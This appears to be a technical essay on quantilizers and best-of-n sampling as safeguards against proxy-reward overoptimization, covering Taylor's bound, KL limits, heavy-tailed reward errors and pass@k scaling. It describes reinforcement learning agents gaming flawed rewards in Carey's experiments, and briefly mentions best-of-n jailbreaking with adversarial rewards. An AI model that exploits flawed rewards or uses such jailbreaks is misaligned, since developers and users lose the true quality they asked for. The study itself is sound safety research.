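In the ten-answer example, answer 10, with its invented source, has a hidden cost of 10. Its base probability is 10%, so the base distribution has an expected cost of 1. A 0.3-quantilizer chooses equally among answers 8, 9 and 10, which raises the expected cost to about 3.3. This is exactly 1/0.3 times the base cost, the maximum the bound allows, because the only costly answer also has the highest score.

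Taylor also proved that no other strategy with this guarantee achieves a higher expected score. Suppose a strategy returned some output y with probability above p(y)/q. If the cost were 1/p(y) for that output and zero for all others, the base distribution's expected cost would be 1 and the strategy's would be more than 1/q, which breaks the guarantee. A strategy that keeps the guarantee for every possible cost must therefore give each output at most 1/q times its base probability. Under that cap, a strategy maximizes expected score by giving the highest-scoring output its maximum probability, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This happens after the top fraction q of the base distribution, so the resulting strategy is a quantilizer.

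### Threshold sampling as a quantilizer

Threshold sampling from a language model is already a practical quantilizer, although LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Threshold sampling qualifies because it discards the outputs below the threshold and returns the rest in their base proportions. Here q is the fraction of base outputs that reach the threshold, and the KL divergence from the base distribution is log(1/q).

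A fixed score threshold corresponds to a different q for each prompt. If 30% of answers reach the threshold on an easy prompt, only one in 10,000 might reach it on a hard one, and threshold sampling could then make a harmful answer 10,000 times likelier. To keep q constant, a developer has to estimate a separate threshold for each prompt from a batch of scored answers. A developer can also draw 100 answers and return one of the ten best at random. Each of the 100 answers then has at most a one-in-ten chance of being returned, so no answer becomes more than 10 times likelier than under the base distribution.

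The number of draws measures how strong the selection was. Its average, 1/q, is also the factor in Taylor's bound. Beirami and colleagues prove that if the method accepts its M-th draw, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) is an unbiased estimate of the divergence, log(1/q). A sampler that accepts its tenth draw would record about 2.8 nats. Single estimates vary a lot, so a developer would average them over many runs.

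Sampling takes too much compute when q is very small, since a one-in-a-million quantilizer needs a million draws per answer. Training a network to behave like a quantilizer would avoid those draws, but a contributor to a discussion on Forethought's newsletter says that how to do this is an open problem. A trained network would also only approximate the quantilizer's distribution, and a small error in a rare output's probability could push it above the cap.

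### The same guarantee for best-of-n

Best-of-n can return a harmful output only if at least one of its n draws is harmful. If harmful outputs have a total base probability of p, then

P(best-of-n returns a harmful output) ≤ 1 − (1−p)^n ≤ np

The first bound is exact when the reward model scores every harmful output above every harmless one. Applied to a single output, the second bound means that no output can become more than n times as likely as it was under the base model. The exact formula from Beirami and colleagues gives the same cap, because F^n − (F⁻)^n factors into F − F⁻, the output's base probability, times a sum of n terms that are each at most 1. The cap therefore holds even when answers repeat or scores tie, unlike the formula for the KL divergence.

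Taylor's bound on expected cost also holds for best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) calculates the expected reward of best-of-n by averaging the reward at each quantile u with weight n·u^(n−1). The same calculation works for hidden cost. Since u is at most 1, the weight never exceeds n, so the expected hidden cost is at most n times that of the base distribution.

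Both caps hold because a method that only returns outputs it has drawn cannot return a harmful one more often than it draws one. The expected number of harmful draws is p times the average number of draws. Best-of-10 always takes 10 draws and a 0.1-quantilizer takes 10 on average, so both have a cap of 10. This argument doesn't depend on the reward model, so the cap would hold even if an attacker had written the scoring function.

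The worst cases differ when harmful outputs are fairly common:

| Base probability of harm | Worst case, best-of-10 | Worst case, 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 in a million | 10 in a million | 10 in a million |

If harmful outputs make up the whole top tenth of the ranking, the quantilizer always returns one. Best-of-10 returns a harmless output whenever all ten draws are harmless, which happens 35% of the time.

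These are worst cases, and selection often makes harm rarer. If the reward model ranks a rare harmful output near the median, best-of-10 returns it about 50 times less often than the base model does. But the cap helps little when p is not small. With a base probability of 1%, best-of-500 can return a harmful output 99% of the time. Beirami and colleagues also warn that attackers can use best-of-n with an adversarial reward to jailbreak a model, or get around its safety training.

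### Comparing win rates

Since best-of-n and quantilization have similar guarantees, we can compare them by their win rates, meaning how often their output beats a fresh base output on the proxy. Best-of-n wins n/(n+1) of the time when there are no ties. A q-quantilizer can lose only when the fresh output is also in the top fraction q, and then it loses half the time, so its win rate is 1 − q/2.

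| Method | Cap on density ratio | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10 | 2.30 | 0.95 | 10 |
| Quantilizer, q ≈ 0.25 | 4.1 | 1.40 | 0.88 | 4.1 |

With the same cap of 10, the quantilizer wins 95% of the time and best-of-10 wins 91%. This follows from Taylor's optimality proof. The quantilizer makes every output in the top tenth 10 times more likely, while best-of-10 reaches that factor only at the very top of the ranking. At the 90th percentile, best-of-10's factor is only 3.9, and it puts the rest of its probability on outputs below the top tenth. For large n, a quantilizer with the same cap loses about half as often as best-of-n.

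At the same KL divergence of 1.40 nats, best-of-10 wins 91% of the time and the quantilizer 88%. Win rate for a given divergence is highest when the logarithm of the density ratio rises linearly with the quantile. Best-of-n comes close to this, and best-of-10 reaches 90.91% when the highest win rate possible for any method at 1.40 nats is 90.95%. A quantilizer at this divergence instead gives equal weight to every output above about the 75th percentile and drops the rest. Beirami and colleagues find the same ordering when they plot win rate against KL divergence for a model with three possible outputs, where best-of-n is almost optimal and threshold sampling does worse.

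A quantilizer is therefore the better choice for a developer who is worried about a rare disaster that the proxy might favor, or who wants the highest proxy reward from a given number of draws. Best-of-n is better for staying close to the model's usual behavior overall.

### Why a limit on KL divergence protects less

The KL penalty used in training does not cap the probability of any single output. Suppose a harmful event has a base probability of one in a million, and a new policy (a rule for producing outputs) makes it happen 41% of the time but otherwise behaves like the base model. The event is now 410,000 times likelier, which contributes 0.41 × ln(410,000), or 5.3 nats, to the KL divergence. Every other output is 0.59 times as likely as before, which subtracts 0.3 nats. The total KL divergence is 5 nats, about the same as for best-of-400, yet best-of-400 keeps the event's probability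 below 0.04%.

The table shows how high an event's probability can rise within a given KL divergence if its base probability is one in a million.

| KL divergence (nats) | Any policy | Best-of-n | Threshold sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.0006% | 0.0003% |
| 3 | 26% | 0.005% | 0.002% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.04% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 76% | 5.8% | 2.2% |

Making the event rarer doesn't help much. If its base probability were one in a billion, a policy with a divergence of 7.8 nats could still raise it to 41%.

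*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not exponentially rare, some policies can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a KL divergence from the base model close to zero, while their true reward is no better than the base model's. Such a policy returns outputs that the reward model overrates by a huge amount t, but only a fraction c/t of the time. The average proxy reward rises by about c, and the divergence shrinks toward zero as t grows. Best-of-n cannot do this, because it makes each output at most n times as likely as it is under the base model, which keeps the average overrating within n times its base value.

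The worst case may not arise in practice. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found rewards mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would overrate. The highest-scoring text they found had a probability of roughly e^−1340 under the chat model Llama 2. A policy that returned it only 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.4 nats and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Best-of-n would not select such a rare output either, since no practical number of draws would include it.

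Sriraman and Block compare a target policy with the base model using the E_M-divergence, which adds up how far the policy's probability for each output exceeds a cap of M times the base probability. With M = 400, it is zero for best-of-400 and about 0.41 for the policy that produces the harmful event 41% of the time, although both have a KL divergence of 5 nats.

### When the guarantee is useful

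A bound on hidden cost is useful only if the gain in true reward is worth the extra risk. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, compares the true reward that quantilization, imitation and optimization can guarantee. Imitation means copying the base distribution, and optimization means taking the action with the highest proxy reward. If the true reward is never above the proxy reward, and the base distribution's average hidden cost is k, a q-quantilizer guarantees an average true reward of at least

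(average proxy reward of the quantilizer) − k/q

Suppose the proxy reward is uniformly distributed from 0 to 100 under the base distribution and k is 0.5. Imitation guarantees 49.5. A 0.1-quantilizer has an average proxy reward of 95 and a hidden cost of at most 5, so it guarantees 90. A 0.01-quantilizer averages 99.5, but its hidden cost could be as high as 50, so it guarantees only 49.5. For best-of-n, the highest guarantee is about 86, at n = 13. If k were 50 or more, neither method could guarantee more than imitation.

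The guarantee also depends on how the reward rises across the base distribution. Carey's post *When to use quantilization* explains that quantilization does better than imitation when some fairly common actions are much better than average. If all the high-scoring actions are extremely rare, q has to be so small that k/q outweighs the gain.

Carey then drops the assumption that the true reward cannot exceed the proxy. If hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not, either imitation or optimization offers a better guarantee than anything in between. If both are unlimited, imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. Maximizing a weighted sum of the proxy reward and an imitation score doesn't solve this, since it tends to select a single action, whose hidden loss may be unlimited.

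Hidden gains matter because they can cancel out hidden losses in the average. Suppose a base distribution takes two actions equally often, one with an unseen benefit of 100 and the other with an unseen harm of 100. If the proxy scores the harmful action higher, a 0.5-quantilizer takes it every time. Taylor's bound still holds, because the expected harm has only doubled, from 50 to 100. But a developer who had observed only that the base distribution does no net harm would not have expected this. MIRI lists this problem among the method's weaknesses, along with guarantees that weaken over repeated choices.

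According to *When to use quantilization*, it is unrealistic to assume that hidden gains are limited for a fully autonomous system, whose ordinary actions might have enormous effects in either direction. The assumption is more plausible for a narrow task where doing slightly better than a person is enough, and where the designer has conveyed everything important through either the reward or the demonstrations. In 2019 Carey thought it was still unclear whether any important real task met these conditions.

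### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilization on three simulated control tasks with deliberately flawed rewards:

- In Mountain Car, a car between two hills has to reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. Carey recorded 901 human attempts.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. Carey and a student volunteer supplied 3,835 attempts.
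- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game score, which a player can drive up by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true reward subtracts a penalty for doing so. Carey used 380 games from a public dataset.

For each task, Carey trained an imitator on all the human attempts and quantilizers on only the highest-scoring ones. He compared them with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy. All three reinforcement learning agents exploited the flaw. The car stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers earned a higher true reward than these agents on every task.

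The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator, but those with larger q barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The theoretical guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, where the hidden penalty could never turn into a gain, so the best result, in Hopper, came without that guarantee. The experiments support quantilization as an alternative to optimizing a flawed reward, but they give little reason to prefer it to imitation.

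Carey points to two sources of error that the theory leaves out. The quantilizers learned from a limited sample of human behavior, and the networks only approximated the distribution they were supposed to copy. The samples were very small at low q. The top 1% was 38 attempts in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and about 4 in Video Pinball, which may partly explain why Hopper had the best results. Threshold sampling from a language model avoids both problems if the model is the base distribution, because one can draw as many samples as needed without training a second network.

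### The objection that quantilizers are weak optimizers

Critics of quantilization argue that a q-quantilizer is equivalent to a perfect optimizer that can output only log2(1/q) bits. Suppose a pseudo-random number generator produces a long, fixed list of strategies drawn from the base distribution. With q = 1/1,024, about one strategy in 1,024 belongs to the top fraction q, so one will almost certainly appear within the first few thousand. An optimizer could specify that strategy by its position in the list, which takes little more than 10 bits. Conversely, if the base distribution consists of random strings, any particular 10-bit strategy has a probability of around 1/1,024, so a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q would do at least as well as the best 10-bit strategy. The critics conclude that quantilizing a powerful AI doesn't make it safe if limiting it to short outputs doesn't.

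Best-of-n fits this description, since choosing one of 1,024 samples takes exactly 10 bits. But the claim that a quantilizer can match any short strategy depends on the base distribution being random. Suppose people steer a coffee-making robot with a joystick and succeed about half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer over their attempts would usually make coffee, and the selection would add only 2 bits of choice among things people already do. If the base distribution were random motor commands instead, the robot would nearly always just twitch. Getting coffee would then require an extremely small q, and the cap of 1/q would be too large to rule anything out.

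Two bits of optimization can make a strategy at most four times as likely, so counting bits gives the same limit as Taylor's bound. This equivalence shows that quantilization's safety has to come from the base distribution, though it doesn't refute quantilization.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its underlying generative model to the same extent that it is more powerful, and that it takes a lot of extra sampling for the advantage it brings. Supporters of quantilization can accept this, because they claim only that selection is a less risky way to improve on a safe model than searching for the highest score without limit, not that it makes the model safer.

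### Harms too large to multiply

For some harms, even a small probability becomes too high when multiplied by n. If a model gives a catastrophic answer once in a million samples, best-of-1,000 could give one as often as once in a thousand answers. A service that answers a million questions a day might then go from about one catastrophic answer a day to about a thousand.

The guarantee also requires knowing p, which is hard to measure for rare events. To be 95% confident that an event has a probability below one in a million, a developer needs to draw about 3 million samples without seeing it. To guarantee the same limit after best-of-1,000, the developer has to show that the base probability is below one in a billion, which takes about 3 billion samples. Best-of-n therefore requires n times as many samples for the same guarantee. Taking more samples doesn't help if testers don't recognize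 the harm.

### Errors in the base distribution

Taylor's argument for safety relies on people rarely doing catastrophic things. A language model only approximates what people do, and selection can multiply its errors. Suppose a model matches human behavior except that 0.1% of its outputs are ones that no person would produce. If the reward model scores these highest, best-of-1,000 returns one 63% of the time. The cap still holds relative to the model, but it no longer ensures that the outputs resemble human behavior.

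A perfect imitator might predict a person's action almost with certainty, leaving nothing to choose from. One possible solution is to slightly vary circumstances such as the order in which the person sees the options, then sample from the resulting range of actions. This also produces actions the person would not have taken in the real situation, though most should be reasonable.

Developers now often apply best-of-n to models already trained with reinforcement learning. Such a model's outputs are no longer a sample of human behavior, and no cap limits how far the earlier training moved them. If that training raised the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to 1%, best-of-64 could raise it again to 47%. The 64-fold cap applies only to the second increase. To use it, the developer has to measure how often the trained model gives harmful answers, because the rarity of such answers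 in human writing is little evidence that they are rare in this model's outputs.

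## Estimating how extreme the selected output is

A cap on the density ratio limits how often best-of-n returns a rare output, but it doesn't measure how unusual the selected outputs are. The number of samples determines only the percentile they reach. On average, the winning score is higher than n/(n+1) of the base distribution, or 99.9% for n = 1,000. How far that score is from a typical one depends on how quickly high scores become rare in the upper tail of the distribution.

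### The same percentile under different tails

The table shows the average highest score among n draws from each of three distributions. The normal distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The exponential distribution, in which a score exceeds x with probability e^−x, has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The Pareto distribution with index 2, in which scores start at 1 and exceed x with probability 1/x², has mean 2 and infinite standard deviation.

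| n | Average percentile | Normal | Exponential | Pareto, index 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9 | 1.54 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 99.0 | 2.51 | 5.2 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 3.24 | 7.5 | 56 |

The values in the normal column have no simple formula, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* computes such values by numerical integration. Going from 10 samples to 100 adds 0.97 standard deviations, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.73. The exponential maximum grows by about 2.3 with each of these tenfold increases. An exponential score behaves like the waiting times in the derivation of the KL formula. The first of n events takes 1/n of a minute on average. The next takes another 1/(n − 1), because n − 1 events are still pending, and so on, so the longest wait averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n minutes. The Pareto maximum is about √(πn), so it grows by a factor of about 3.2 when the number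 of samples increases tenfold.

A quick way to estimate the average maximum of n scores is to take the score at the n/(n+1) quantile, as Su Jianlin (2025) does in *Asymptotic Estimation of the Maximum of n Normal Random Variables*. For n = 1,000, this gives 3.09 for the normal distribution, close to the true average of 3.24. For the Pareto distribution it gives 32, but the true average is 56 because a few enormous scores pull it up. Half of all Pareto batches have a maximum below 38.

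Some scores, such as the fraction of tests a program passes, have an upper limit. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, no amount of sampling can raise the average by more than about 1.7 standard deviations.

These distances also depend on the units of the score. Taking the exponential of a normally distributed reward gives it a heavy tail, yet best-of-n picks the same answers. We therefore learn little from a large proxy score unless its units are meaningful, as they are when the score is a trading system's profit.

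### A ceiling on the gain

For scores with normal or lighter tails, the KL divergence limits how far any selection or training method can raise the average. The proof starts by tilting the base distribution p, with any function f of the output in place of the reward. The KL divergence of a new distribution q from this tilted one cannot be negative, and writing it out gives the Donsker–Varadhan inequality:

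E_q[f] ≤ KL(q ‖ p) + log E_p[e^f]

Here E_q and E_p are averages under q and p. Now let f = t·(r − μ), where r is the reward, μ is its base average and t is any positive number. If r is normal with standard deviation σ, the last term equals t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2·KL)/σ, and so

gain ≤ σ·√(2·KL)

A score is called sub-Gaussian if the last term is at most t²σ²/2 for every t. The same bound then holds, although σ may have to be larger than the standard deviation. Mroueh uses this result to explain why rewards in alignment experiments tend to grow with the square root of the divergence. A better algorithm cannot exceed the bound, because the bound depends only on the base distribution's tail.

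For a normal score, the ceiling is 1.67 standard deviations at n = 10, 2.69 at n = 100 and 3.44 at n = 1,000, and best-of-n reaches 92% to 94% of it. The tilted distribution reaches the ceiling exactly, because tilting a normal distribution only shifts it. Su proves a looser limit of √(2·log n) without using the divergence. At n = 4,096, Su's limit is 4.08, Mroueh's is 3.83, and the average maximum in Su's simulation is 3.63.

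The reward can rise faster when its distribution has a fatter tail. For sub-gamma scores, whose tails lie between normal and exponential, Mroueh's upper bound on the gain has an extra term proportional to the KL divergence. For an exponential score, best-of-n raises the average by almost exactly the KL divergence plus 0.58 when n is large.

This is why researchers plot reward against √KL. A normally distributed reward that rises as fast as it can gives a straight line, so a bend means that the reward either isn't normally distributed or isn't rising as fast as it can. The same reward plotted against KL itself would flatten out even if nothing had gone wrong. Gao and colleagues adopted the square root from earlier work by Bai and colleagues, reasoning that KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. For example, shifting a normal distribution by δ standard deviations gives a KL divergence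 of δ²/2 nats. Gao and colleagues' proxy scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to √KL, but the curve bent early on, and a straight line fitted it poorly.

### Properties nobody selected for

The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers can still be ordinary in most respects. Suppose the proxy reward and some other property of the answers, such as length, are jointly normal with correlation ρ. When selection raises the proxy by g standard deviations, it raises the other property by an average of ρ·g standard deviations.

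At n = 1,000, the average of a property that has a correlation of 0.3 with the selection score shifts by 0.3 × 3.24, or about one standard deviation. If the property is length, and base answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 60, the selected answers average about 258 words. Their lengths vary almost as much as before, and about one in six is still shorter than the base average. A property with no correlation keeps its original distribution at every n.

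Best-of-n therefore differs from the direct search for high-scoring text that Kwa and colleagues used, because the winner of a best-of-1,000 batch is something the model would write anyway. This is reassuring about harms unrelated to the score, but less so about harms that a reward model happens to score highly.

The correlation may also change in the tail. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns to favor long answers because length correlates with quality in its training data. Beyond some length, extra words no longer improve the answer, but the reward model still gives longer answers higher scores. A correlation measured on ordinary answers would not reveal this.

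### True reward plus independent error

The true reward is the property that matters most. In the simplest model of a flawed proxy, the proxy reward equals the true reward plus an independent error. A high-scoring answer is likely to have both a higher true reward and a more favorable error than average. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, after regression to the mean, in which people who do unusually well on one test tend to do less well on the next.

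If both parts are normal, the true reward's share of the gain is

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error))

When the true reward and the proxy's noise have equal variances, half of the proxy's gain is a gain in true reward at every n. If both have a standard deviation of 1, best-of-10 raises the proxy by 2.18 and the true reward by 1.09, and best-of-1,000 raises them by 4.58 and 2.29. A perfect proxy would raise the true reward by 3.24 at n = 1,000. With the noisy proxy, it takes about 42 samples to match the true gain that a perfect proxy gives with 10.

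In this model, a developer who trusts the proxy will expect twice the improvement that users get, but more sampling never makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues derive the same formula and point out that it cannot explain why the true reward eventually fell in their experiments. Either the errors were not well-behaved noise or something else also went wrong.

An absolute limit on the proxy's error also limits how far the true gain can fall short of the proxy gain. If the proxy is never off by more than ε, the two gains differ by at most 2ε times the total variation distance, as in Mroueh's bound for best-of-n. That distance never exceeds 1, so the shortfall is at most 2ε, and any larger proxy gain guarantees some true gain.

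### Heavy-tailed error

Kwa and colleagues show that the tail of the error can decide the outcome. They study threshold sampling, with V as the true reward, X as an independent error and V + X as the proxy. As the threshold t rises, they prove two opposite results:

- The average true reward returns to the base average if V has a finite mean, X is subexponential and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter than that of X. "Subexponential" means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. "Sufficiently lighter" means that t^p·P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero for some p above 1.
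- The average true reward grows without limit if V has a finite mean but no upper bound, and P(X > t+1)/P(X > t) goes to zero. The second condition makes the tail of the error thinner than any exponential.

If the proxy's error has a heavy tail, a very high proxy score nearly always comes from a very large error. Because that error is independent of quality, the selected answer is no better than a random one. If the tail is thin, each extra point of error is much less likely than the last, so the highest scores come from answers that also have a high true reward.

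The table shows the average true reward when true reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The normal and exponential errors also have a standard deviation of 1, and the Pareto error has index 2.

| Threshold sampling keeps | Normal error | Exponential error | Pareto error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 0.97 | 0.7 |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.38 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

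With Pareto error, the true reward peaks at a little over 0.8 when selection keeps roughly the top fifth, then falls back toward zero. Noise unrelated to quality can therefore produce the whole rise and fall. With exponential error, an intermediate case that neither result covers, the true reward levels off at 1, and further selection only increases the error.

The results for threshold sampling also apply to best-of-n. Given the runner-up's score, the winner is a random base output that scores higher. The runner-up's score is therefore the threshold, and it rises with n.

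Kwa and colleagues also consider the tilted distribution that KL-penalized training aims for. They prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the true reward grows without limit as the penalty approaches zero. Their definition of "light-tailed" includes exponential errors, but the result needs a further condition for those, because once the penalty is small enough, the exponential weights have an infinite average and no tilted distribution exists.

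Whether the proxy's error is independent of the true reward matters as much as the error's tail. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for answers whose true reward is above 1 or below −1, and adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to all the others. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality, and its errors have thin tails. Yet the highest scores almost all belong to mediocre answers with large positive noise, so the average true reward only approaches 1 as selection gets harder. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but it is 1 because the best of the mediocre answers need the least noise to reach a high score.

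### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller reward model based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and had Starling score 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. They then compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which uses the largest observations to estimate how heavy a tail is.

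The Pythia model's scores for random tokens looked approximately normal. So did Starling's scores for Llama's texts, which is the more relevant test because a chat model is a more realistic base distribution than random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous because their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, with one outlier, but the Hill estimator was consistent with a light tail.

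This is moderately good evidence for best-of-n at ordinary sample sizes. With 16,000 texts, about 16 fall in the top 0.1%, the region that best-of-1,000 mostly selects from. The sample provides little evidence about selection at one in a million. Llama also generated the texts from five random starting tokens instead of real user prompts. The test measured the proxy score rather than its error, but Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error, because heavy tails in the error would be visible in the score unless heavy tails in the true reward cancelled them out.

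If the errors are light-tailed, they cannot by themselves explain why true reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent, because the features that a reward model overrates may also make an answer worse. They allow for other explanations, such as heavier-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models than in the open ones.

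One possible remedy is to transform a heavy-tailed reward so that its tail becomes light. This can help training with a KL penalty, but best-of-n still selects the same answer if the transformation preserves the order of the scores. Clipping the scores at a maximum does change the result, because best-of-n then picks at random among the answers at the maximum.

### Reaching rare correct answers

If a proof checker or a good test suite selects the output, the error is close to zero, and success depends only on how soon sampling produces a correct answer. Researchers measure this with coverage, also called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p in each sample, coverage is 1 − (1−p)^k.

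Brown, Juravsky and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, an open DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models solved none of those problems even with 10,000 samples, so some correct answers were either impossible for them to produce or too rare to find.

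Coverage across a whole benchmark often rises slowly, even though the chance of failing on any one problem shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to problems with tiny success rates. After k attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those whose success rate per attempt, p, is below about 1/k. If the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the unsolved share falls like k^−b. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same law by rewriting the average over problems in terms of k·p. Taking ten times as many samples cuts the number of unsolved problems to about a tenth if success rates are uniformly distributed (b = 1), but only to 79% if b is 0.1.

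The same mathematics applies to harmful outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues found power laws in data on repeated attempts to jailbreak several leading models with 159 harmful prompts. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose attack success rate rose faster than a power law. Every prompt worked on it within the sampling budget, so there were no very resistant prompts to slow the rise.

Extrapolating from a small sample is risky, since the first few attempts mostly reveal the easier problems. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fitted a distribution of success rates to the raw counts and spent more samples on the hardest problems. Their predictions matched the results of 10,000 samples per problem much better than a straight line fitted on logarithmic axes. However, the method assumes the model has some chance of solving every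 problem, so it cannot identify problems the model will never solve.

More recent measurements show that the first few dozen samples can add a great deal but later ones often add little. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports repeated runs on difficult mathematics problems. *Blind Spots* (2026) tests small models on tasks in a computer terminal, and *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) covers formal proofs that the Lean proof checker can verify.

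| Model and task | Fewer samples | More samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, FrontierMath | 29% at 1 | 46% at 32 |
| ChatGPT Agent, FrontierMath | 27% at 1 | 49% at 16 |
| Tmax-9B, terminal tasks | 55% at 1 | 84% at 32 |
| Pythagoras-Prover-32B, MiniF2F | 89.8% at 32 | 93.0% at 2,048 |

For GPT-5, the first doubling of the number of samples added 5.4 percentage points, and the doubling from 16 to 32 added 1.5. Epoch AI then sampled ten randomly chosen unsolved problems another 100 times each, with no successes. For any one problem, 100 failures rule out only success rates above about 3%. Epoch AI similarly points out that a model that gets each step of a ten-step solution right half the time would need 709 samples for an even chance of a complete solution.

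Pythagoras-Prover-32B left 10.2% of its problems unsolved after 32 samples and 7.0% after 2,048, which corresponds to a b of about 0.09. A better base distribution can help more than extra sampling. The 4-billion-parameter version solved 89.8% with 2,048 samples, while *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) reports 88.9% with 8,192 samples from a 671-billion-parameter model.

Further training can also make rare answers common. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that base models already produced correct answers to many problems within 128 or 1,024 samples. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can make a model lose some of these rare solutions. But *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal specifications of programs, and after reinforcement learning the model solved 88.2% of problems with eight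 samples, more than the 85.7% it had solved with 256 samples before.

For the strongest models, even a solution to an open problem may not be a rare output. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports repeated attempts by GPT-6 Astra at unsolved conjectures. The model resolved one conjecture in all six attempts, another in all four, and two others in one of three attempts each. The attempts varied in budget and set-up, so these success rates are only rough estimates of p. Successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, which makes drawing thousands of samples per problem impractical.

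High coverage is weaker evidence of ability when a model can guess the answers. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) warns that when answers are short numbers, success at large k increasingly reflects luck. Guessing may help explain why coverage for Pythia-160M, a very small model, rose from 0.27% to 57% on a set of mathematics problems in the experiments by Brown and colleagues. Lucky guesses are much less likely to succeed in Lean proofs, and Epoch AI considers such guesses negligible on FrontierMath because most answers are large numbers or complicated expressions.

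Without a reliable checker, selection fails to use most of this coverage. When Brown and colleagues increased the number of samples per mathematics problem from 100 to 10,000 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best result from majority voting or a reward model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) examined 185 sets of scored answers and found that the median accuracy curve came within about three percentage points of its best value by ten samples.

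The expected maximum helps explain this plateau. Suppose one of 1,000 samples is correct, and the reward model scores correct answers one standard deviation higher than wrong ones on average, with normal scores in both groups. The correct answer gets the top score only about 2% of the time, because it has to outscore the best of 999 wrong answers, which is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the wrong answers' mean.

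## Finding the point where more selection lowers true quality

Beyond some n, drawing more samples may lower the average true reward. The n at which this happens depends on the reward model's errors, which the KL formula does not account for, so researchers have to find it by experiment.

### Measuring every n from one batch

For each of many prompts, the experimenter does the following:

1. Draw a large batch of N outputs from the base distribution.
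2. Score the outputs with the proxy and sort them from lowest to highest.
3. Obtain a true score for each output from human judges, an answer key or a stronger reward model.
4. Estimate the average true score of best-of-n for every n up to N.

Drawing fresh outputs for each n would be wasteful. A single estimate for every n up to 1,000 would take 500,500 outputs per prompt. In an appendix to the WebGPT paper, Nakano and colleagues give a method that needs only one batch. They average the result of best-of-n over every possible choice of n outputs from the N available. The output with proxy rank i, counting from the lowest, wins when the other n − 1 outputs all come from the i − 1 below it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, and R(i) for the true score of the output at rank i, the estimate is

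Σ R(i) · C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)

with the sum running from i = n to N.

Suppose a batch has four outputs with true scores of 3, 5, 8 and 4, in order of increasing proxy score. For n = 2 there are six possible pairs. The lowest-ranked output never wins, and the others win one, two and three pairs, so their weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The estimate is (5 + 16 + 12)/6 = 5.5. The same four outputs give the whole curve:

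| n | Weights, lowest to highest proxy rank | Estimated true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 5.5 |
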